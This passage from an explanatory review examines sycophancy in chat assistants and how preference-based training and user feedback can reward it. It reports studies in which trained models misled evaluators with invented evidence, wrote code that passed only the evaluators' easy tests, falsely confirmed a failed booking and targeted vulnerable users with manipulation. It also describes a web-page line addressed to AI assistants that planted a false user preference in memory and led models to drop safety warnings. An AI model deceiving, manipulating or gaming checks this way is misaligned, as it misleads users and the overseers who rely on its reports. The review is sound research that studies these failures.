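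The second study did measure performance. 198 people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. An AI grader scored each draft from 0 to 5. Scores improved by an average of 0.3 points, and final quality did not differ significantly across personas. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona changed the final score by an estimated 0.03 points (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18). This interval rules out a large benefit but not one of 0.15 points, half the average improvement. These emails may also be too easy for honest criticism to make much difference.

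The benchmarks tested only whether the assistant resisted users who argued for wrong answers. An assistant that never changed its answer would do well on such a test, but it would also hold out when the user was right. Some of the objective persona's 81.9% accuracy could therefore come from stubbornness.

### Whether users dislike the disagreement or its tone

People may give a critical assistant low ratings because of its manner. The objective persona's ratings dropped most on respect, the rating most directly about manner, although its instructions told it to be respectful. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary agreement and tone separately. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the critical assistant condemned people's behaviour outright. A human adviser who did that in every conversation would probably get poor ratings too, even from people who wanted honest advice.

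If tone explains the ratings, the dissociation is easier to fix, because a designer could keep the corrections and make them more tactful. Better wording will help less if people dislike learning that they are wrong.

The best evidence against the objection comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiment that varied tone. The researchers took GPT-4o's replies that sided with the user and had the model rewrite them in the same style with the opposite verdict. They also made a warm, informal version of each. People rated the replies that sided with the user higher than critical replies in the same style, so the verdict itself affected ratings. Warmth had no significant effect on rated quality or willingness to return.

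Endorsement did affect moral trust, which is people's belief in the AI's integrity. Based on the published estimates, endorsement appears to have raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like and by almost nothing when it was warm. This interaction was only just significant, but it suggests that warmth can remove one of the disadvantages of an honest reply.

Warmth is also different from tact. A reply can have a friendly tone and still tell the user bluntly that they are in the wrong. A tactful reply might acknowledge why the user was upset before describing how the other person saw the situation. The experiment did not test tactful replies, so much of the objection remains unanswered.

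PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that validation drove people's enjoyment in Rathje and colleagues' political conversations. An assistant can validate a person without agreeing, by recognising their reasons and still giving evidence against their conclusion. In the number puzzle, the assistant that praised people led to no fewer discoveries than the default one, although Batista and Griffiths did not report a test of that difference. Assistants may therefore be able to please users with praise without misleading them with selective evidence.

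The debugging experiment offers some support for this. Its less sycophantic chatbot corrected students in a friendly way, for example by praising an idea and then pointing out a misconception. The students did far better with it and did not rate it significantly lower. But they had less at stake personally than people discussing their own behaviour, so they may have minded correction less.

A direct test would vary an assistant's tact and agreement independently on tasks with right answers, and measure both users' results and their ratings of the assistant. Users would need to be right in some cases, so that an assistant could not do well by always disagreeing. The test would also need to include both impersonal and personal tasks, because tactful correction might lower an assistant's ratings when the subject is the user but not when it is code.

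## How preference ratings shape model training

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's ratings, so a mismatch between what people like and what helps them can affect how a model behaves. Misleading ratings can matter more in training than in a designer's one-time choice of interface, because the trained assistant can repeat the error in every conversation. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the assistant to give answers that a reward model scores highly.

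### From comparisons to a trained assistant

1. The developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions, usually because it has learned to imitate example answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The recorded choices are the preference data.
3. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.
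4. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers *A* and *B* to the same prompt *x*,

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*)))),

where *P* is the probability that a rater prefers *A*, *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*) are the rewards of the two answers, and *e* is about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share *P* of raters prefers *A*, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

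In the fourth step, an assistant that pursued reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore penalise it for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained assistant gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the starting model. The average is over the trained assistant's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the average of ln(π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)) over the same answers, and is zero when the policies are identical. The KL weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes that distance.

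This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ λ) ÷ *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training takes the starting model's habits and reweights them by reward, and the reweighting is stronger when λ is small.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-*N* sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The software draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers often use this method to approximate training with less compute, and a larger *N* corresponds to stronger training.

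### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the assistant can either agree or correct it. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405. The starting model agrees 10% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. With a KL weight of 0.1, training multiplies these odds by *e*^(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 58. The new odds are 6.4 to 1, so the trained assistant agrees 86.5% of the time. It corrects the user in the other 13.5% of cases, although 40% of raters preferred the correction.

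The penalty stops the share from reaching 100%. Moving from 10% to 86.5% raises the average reward by 0.31 and the penalty by 0.16. Moving from 86.5% to 100% would raise the reward by another 0.05 but the penalty by another 0.07.

The table shows how often the trained assistant would agree under other conditions, if the starting model agreed 10% of the time.

| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | KL weight of 1 | KL weight of 0.5 | KL weight of 0.1 |
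|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 12% | 14% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 20% | 86.5% |
| 70% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |

In the first row, where a modest majority of raters prefers the correction, the same training almost eliminates false agreement.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what a real assistant will do. They depend on four assumptions: raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model has learned those choices without error, training reaches the exact optimum, and all agreeable answers receive one reward and all corrections another. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training usually stops short of the optimum.

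Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the last assumption and let rewards vary within each kind of answer. If *a*(*y*) is 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't, then at the optimum

change in agreement = Cov(*a*(*y*), *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ λ)) ÷ *Z*(*x*),

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive, which happens when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. A model that never agrees with a false belief to begin with has no such habit to amplify.

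Agreeable answers can also win most comparisons without becoming more common. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings with a correction, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because that correction is excellent. They would win about 54% of comparisons overall, but light training would make them slightly less common because its effect depends on the average difference in reward, which is 0.9 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99), or about −0.09.

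Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view to each. They had a language model write 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeable answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-*N* sampling increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

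### What preference data reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence that raters reward agreement. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked when the other features were equal.

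Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response was preferred, though not always the best. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but in the idealised calculation with a KL weight of 0.1, a 56% preference for a behaviour would raise its frequency from 10% of responses to 55%. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred, so sycophancy was only one of several influences on training.

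Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic answers, which endorsed the misconception, with answers that corrected it. The model that Anthropic had used to score answers when training Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

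The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement itself, since the sycophantic answers gave reasons and the bare corrections didn't. The researchers also made the test deliberately tough by choosing each sycophantic answer as the one with the highest reward out of 4,096 attempts. Their results suggest that a developer can avoid some sycophancy by making corrections more informative, as long as raters or reward models can tell which explanation is true.

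However, agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used an AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The data came from HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which collects comparisons from people in five countries.

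| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Share more agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Excluding ties, people in two of the datasets preferred the more agreeable answer almost as often as in the 60% example. But the preference was often strongest when users had made valid claims, so these figures don't measure how many raters want assistants to endorse mistakes. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

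Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters generally want flattery. Ratings could still cause sycophancy indirectly. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can learn to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. The researchers did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not measure how strong this effect would be.

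The difference between datasets may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold the misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result for moral claims fits this idea, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

### Training that raised approval but not correctness

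A bias in preference data is harmful only if training carries it into the assistant and the assistant's users fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for both using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

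The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and once with a reward model based on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with human judgements at .59, almost as well as two people's judgements correlated with each other (.63).

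Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers a model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had 3 minutes for each question, and the students had 10 minutes for each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
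|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, rewards from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved more answers after training and became much worse at spotting the wrong ones. In the first case they did worse than chance. Approving a wrong answer here amounts to overreliance, so RLHF had made overreliance more likely.

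The trained models' answers were harder to check. Evaluators spent as long on them as on the other answers, or slightly longer, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong choices and invented more convincing evidence, in one case economic statistics that the evaluator cited as proof. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators thought of, though one such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests.

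Confident wording may add to the problem. Wen and colleagues cite *Human feedback is not gold standard*, a 2023 paper by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, for the finding that people approve flawed answers if the wording is assertive. In Wen and colleagues' own experiment, evaluators more often marked a model's wrong arguments as correct with complete confidence after the model was trained. But the researchers did not vary tone separately from evidence, so it is unclear from their results how much of the change came from wording.

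The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Stronger models would get many of these questions right, so they would have fewer wrong answers to defend. The time limits also made the answers hard to check, although the raters who supply preference data often spend even less time on each answer.

### Training on feedback from users

Paid raters compare answers to a prompt, but ordinary users often leave only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on such votes. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had other language models play the users.

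Some simulated users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use, and gave better feedback if it did. Others asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions in a way that revealed their opinions. In a fourth setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error.

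Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging harmful wishes and endorsing extreme political views. In the booking task, it learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Unlike flattery, a false confirmation can earn a good rating from a user who would never knowingly accept it, because the user rates the response before finding out that there is no ticket.

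In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The training formula helps explain why feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this. The formula has a separate optimum for each prompt *x*, so the assistant can have a different policy for each type of user if the prompt reveals the user's type.

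The simulated vulnerable users were fairly easy to recognise because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues also wrote the rules by which simulated users rewarded harmful answers, so their experiment shows what training on such feedback can do but does not measure how many real users give it.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

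### Sycophancy in models from 2026

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families to find out when sycophancy appears. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not establish that ratings are the cause. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy.

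Developers now also use AI judges in place of some human raters, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions equated the value with agreement. The one for supportiveness, for instance, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers then picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, they trained a small model for 1,000 steps under instructions that emphasised it, and again under instructions that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. Repeating the comparison with 20 random values produced mixed effects.

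The same study tested 14 finished models with 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. With no other context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Placing a one-paragraph user profile before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus.

On this test, sycophancy therefore persists in some models from 2026 but is close to absent in others. The newest models in the study were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study tested only the finished versions of the commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining sycophancy comes from human ratings.

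### Ratings given after the outcome is known

If people rate an answer before they know how it turned out, one remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight feedback in *RLHS*. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate the outcomes. After a simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy, another model checks whether the product has the features the shopper needed. The shopper then rates the chatbot with that knowledge, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes.

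The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. They then recruited 200 people, half for each version, to shop for a product that met a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and were allowed to return it. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot again.

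The researchers scored each decision's utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
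| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots equally, but those using the one trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. First ratings correlated significantly with utility only for the other chatbot. Once people learned the outcome, their second ratings clearly favoured the better chatbot, so preference and performance were no longer decoupled.

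Although the participants were human, a language model produced the ratings used for training. The method is also unusually well suited to shopping for a product with one required feature, because the outcome is clear and easy to simulate. Simulating whether career advice or an essay plan worked out would be much harder. Even when people can wait for the real outcome, they may not know whether the assistant's advice caused it.

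### Rewards for correct results

A developer can avoid ratings when software can check the answer. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with rewards for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. On the reading questions, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the model's explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

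The check also has to be thorough. The programming model that misled evaluators was also rewarded for passing tests, but only the two easiest ones. For plans like those in the maths and trivia experiment, where users' preferences barely predicted success, a developer could reward the model according to how well people do with its plans. Many people would have to carry out each plan, which would cost much more than asking them which one looks better.

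### Corrected reward models and better raters

A developer who still wants to use ratings can try to correct the reward model. Sharma and colleagues did this by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. With this change, best-of-*N* sampling produced less sycophantic answers than with the uncorrected model, though an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth would do much better. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from an assistant instructed to be sycophantic and selected the best one. The selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the uncorrected reward model and 25% with the ideal one.

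Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the 60% example, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the advantage that raters gave the agreeable answer, and the assistant still agrees 10% of the time. The method preserves the other effects of training as much as possible, but it does not remove the initial sycophancy. It also needs software that can detect when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and the researchers have not tested it in training. They cite a 2024 study by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* sampling.

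Preference training also makes assistants more useful, which is the case for correcting ratings instead of abandoning them. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2022 papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, in which RLHF improved the quality of answers. Human evaluators judged that quality, so the evidence is open to the same doubts as any other rating. But some of the benefit also shows up in accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select answers from an ordinary assistant, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, even though the reward model had learned partly from human preferences.

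Using expert raters is a plausible remedy, but little direct evidence supports it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced and had passed a screening, yet the trained models still misled them. The study did not compare them with more or less skilled people, or with people who had unlimited time. The reading questions had reliable answers because several people had worked on each one without a time limit, which suggests that time and a second opinion may help as much as expertise. A study could test this by training assistants on ratings from experts and non-experts, with and without time limits, and comparing how often each assistant is right.

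## User feedback in deployed chatbots

Most of the training experiments in the previous section used small models, and several used simulated users. Evidence from commercial chatbots is less controlled, but it comes from real users and from the companies that train on their ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users in a trial had liked, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic.

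### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data.

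Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

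OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

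The A/B test was a weak check on this update. One of its measures was the share of thumbs-up votes, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them. If flattery wins votes, it raises the model's score in both training and the test.

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and why it released the update, but it is less sure what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The company believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

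The explanation is plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. With either new signal alone, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points, but with both it trails by 0.2. A developer who tested each change separately would miss the problem. However, OpenAI does not report testing a model trained on everything except the votes, which would have shown how much the votes contributed.

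OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), gave a simpler cause: the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. It described thumbs votes as a normal part of training, whereas the later account presents the signal based on them as an addition. Both can be true if earlier models had learned from votes in some other way, but neither account explains this. The software developer Simon Willison called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

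Even the second account leaves out how much weight the votes had, how many people took part in the A/B test, and how much more they liked the new model. It also includes no data on whether the update led anyone to a worse decision. The episode is therefore evidence of a conflict between users' ratings and the company's own standards, not a measured performance–preference dissociation.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to hand testing. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B results looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs votes, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

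### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues compared users' votes with what happened in their conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when the paper came out, including Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in preference data.

The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

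- Reality distortion potential is the risk that the AI will give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a suspicion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand moral judgements to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions that depend on their values, for instance by sending a partner messages that the AI has written.

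The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table combines the paper's results with figures from an Anthropic summary.

| Type of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
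| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

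These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Who votes, and when

To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had voted on between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the votes were thumbs-up. For each of the three types, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential.

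The result agrees with the controlled experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies more highly, but it is weaker evidence of a preference. Nobody assigned users to different replies, so we don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Each vote also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been pleased with some other part of it.

Timing could account for some of the difference. Between October 2024 and October 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations, and the thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 76% to 84%. Conversations with disempowerment potential therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. The researchers compared these conversations with the average for the whole period, so timing alone could put their thumbs-up rate up to about four percentage points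 above that average.

People who vote are also self-selected. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied whether a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel or stays neutral. If satisfied users vote 4% of the time when it sides with them and 2% of the time when it stays neutral, while dissatisfied users always vote 1% of the time, then 90% of votes will be thumbs-up in the first case and 82% in the second. The eight-point gap would reflect only who voted. Voting also shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, which may deter people who have discussed something private.

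The researchers checked whether the topic explained the result and found the same pattern in every domain. The pattern is therefore unlikely to arise just because users vote more generously when they discuss relationships than code. This check does not account for differences in who votes within a topic.

### Signs of later regret

In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that reality distortion had actually occurred, and 0.018% contained signs of actual action distortion. Some users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written, then told Claude that the words had not felt like their own and that they should have trusted their intuition. These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

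Thumbs-up rates fell below average in exchanges with signs of actual action or value judgement distortion, but stayed above average in those with signs of actual reality distortion. Anthropic concludes that users tend to like these exchanges at the time but rate them poorly after acting on them.

The way the researchers identified these cases weakens that conclusion. Expressions of regret were among the main signs of action distortion, which selected for unhappy users, while the signs of reality distortion included users telling Claude that it had opened their eyes, which selected for happy ones. The low and high ratings therefore result partly from these definitions. The figure for value judgements may also depend on very few conversations, because the researchers found no actual cases of that type in the December sample.

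Individual cases of regret still show that a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation can miss harm the user later recognises, as the shopping experiment with hindsight ratings found under controlled conditions. Most users with signs of reality distortion kept believing what Claude had confirmed, so a later rating would not reveal this kind of harm.

### How developers use feedback in 2026

Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training chat assistants, although developers now also use synthetic data based on written rules for model behaviour. They warn that training preference models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes could create bad incentives. They do not say how much Anthropic relies on such votes.

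The researchers tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They created 360 conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. A bias in users' votes therefore doesn't have to carry over to the preference model, though this one did little to discourage disempowerment either.

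The study's examples also show how hard disempowerment is to grade. In one, a tired user who has not eaten asks the AI to "just decide for me" between working and taking a break. Both replies recommend eating first. The preference model scored the direct instruction higher (0.838) than the reply that left the decision to the user (−0.139). The grader counted the direct instruction as disempowering, though many people would call it the more helpful answer.

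Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, but that reducing it further will not be enough, because users often seek out these exchanges. Its safeguards mostly examine single exchanges, so they can miss a pattern that develops over a long conversation or several weeks. The company suggests studying patterns at the level of the user and teaching people to notice when they are handing their judgement to an AI.

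### Stored preferences

A user's preference can also affect later answers without further training. Many assistants save notes about a user and apply them in new conversations, so a wish expressed about one question can shape the answer to another. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Remembered as Brief* with 100 scenarios involving everyday decisions on topics such as health, money and safety. Each scenario had two or three critical items, meaning information that would change the decision or protect the user. The conditions differed only in what the assistant remembered about the user.

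The table shows the results when the memory included "Prefers short, simple answers". The last column covers 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy.

| Model | Missed a critical item, neutral memory | Missed a critical item, stored preference | Chose for the user without giving the trade-off, stored preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
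| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

With neutral memory, the models chose for the user at most 3% of the time. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of answers that missed a critical item under the stored preference gave no sign that anything was missing. Users are unlikely to give an answer a thumbs-down for leaving out a warning they never knew about, so their votes would probably not correct the problem.

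A web page can also make a chatbot save a preference that the user never expressed. When Cahyono had the models summarise a news article containing a line addressed to AI assistants, Gemini and DeepSeek always saved the line as the user's wish for short answers without warnings. Gemini then missed a critical item in 93% of later answers, and DeepSeek in 84%. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning", without a warning about carbon monoxide. The Claude and GPT models' answers did not get worse.

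No users took part, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have made worse decisions or preferred the shorter answers. The count of missing items is fairly cautious because two AI judges had to agree that an item was absent. But another AI model wrote the scenarios and Cahyono was the only person to review them, so others might disagree about which items were critical.

Short answers can still include warnings. When the memory recorded that the user preferred brevity, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still said to keep the machine at a distance. Cahyono also tested two remedies in cases where the memory described the user as anxious and the user asked for a simple answer. Telling the model never to omit critical information, and to say when it had left out details, cut Gemini's silent omissions from 54% to 5%. But Gemini still missed a critical item 58% of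 the time, down from 68%. Having the model list the essential points before it looked at the user's profile restored more of the content in four of the five models.

### Well-being and the charge of paternalism

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would opt in. They could also pick the assistant's role, such as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

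The paper's example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest assessment, and rating replies one at a time would not penalise this. The paper proposes three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The second uses a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, such as how much people regretted their decisions, and requires follow-up over time.

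Critics could call it paternalistic to train an assistant to pursue well-being, because people disagree about what a good life is and the company has to adopt some view of it. Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern, since by their definition an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering that user, even if it is meant to help.

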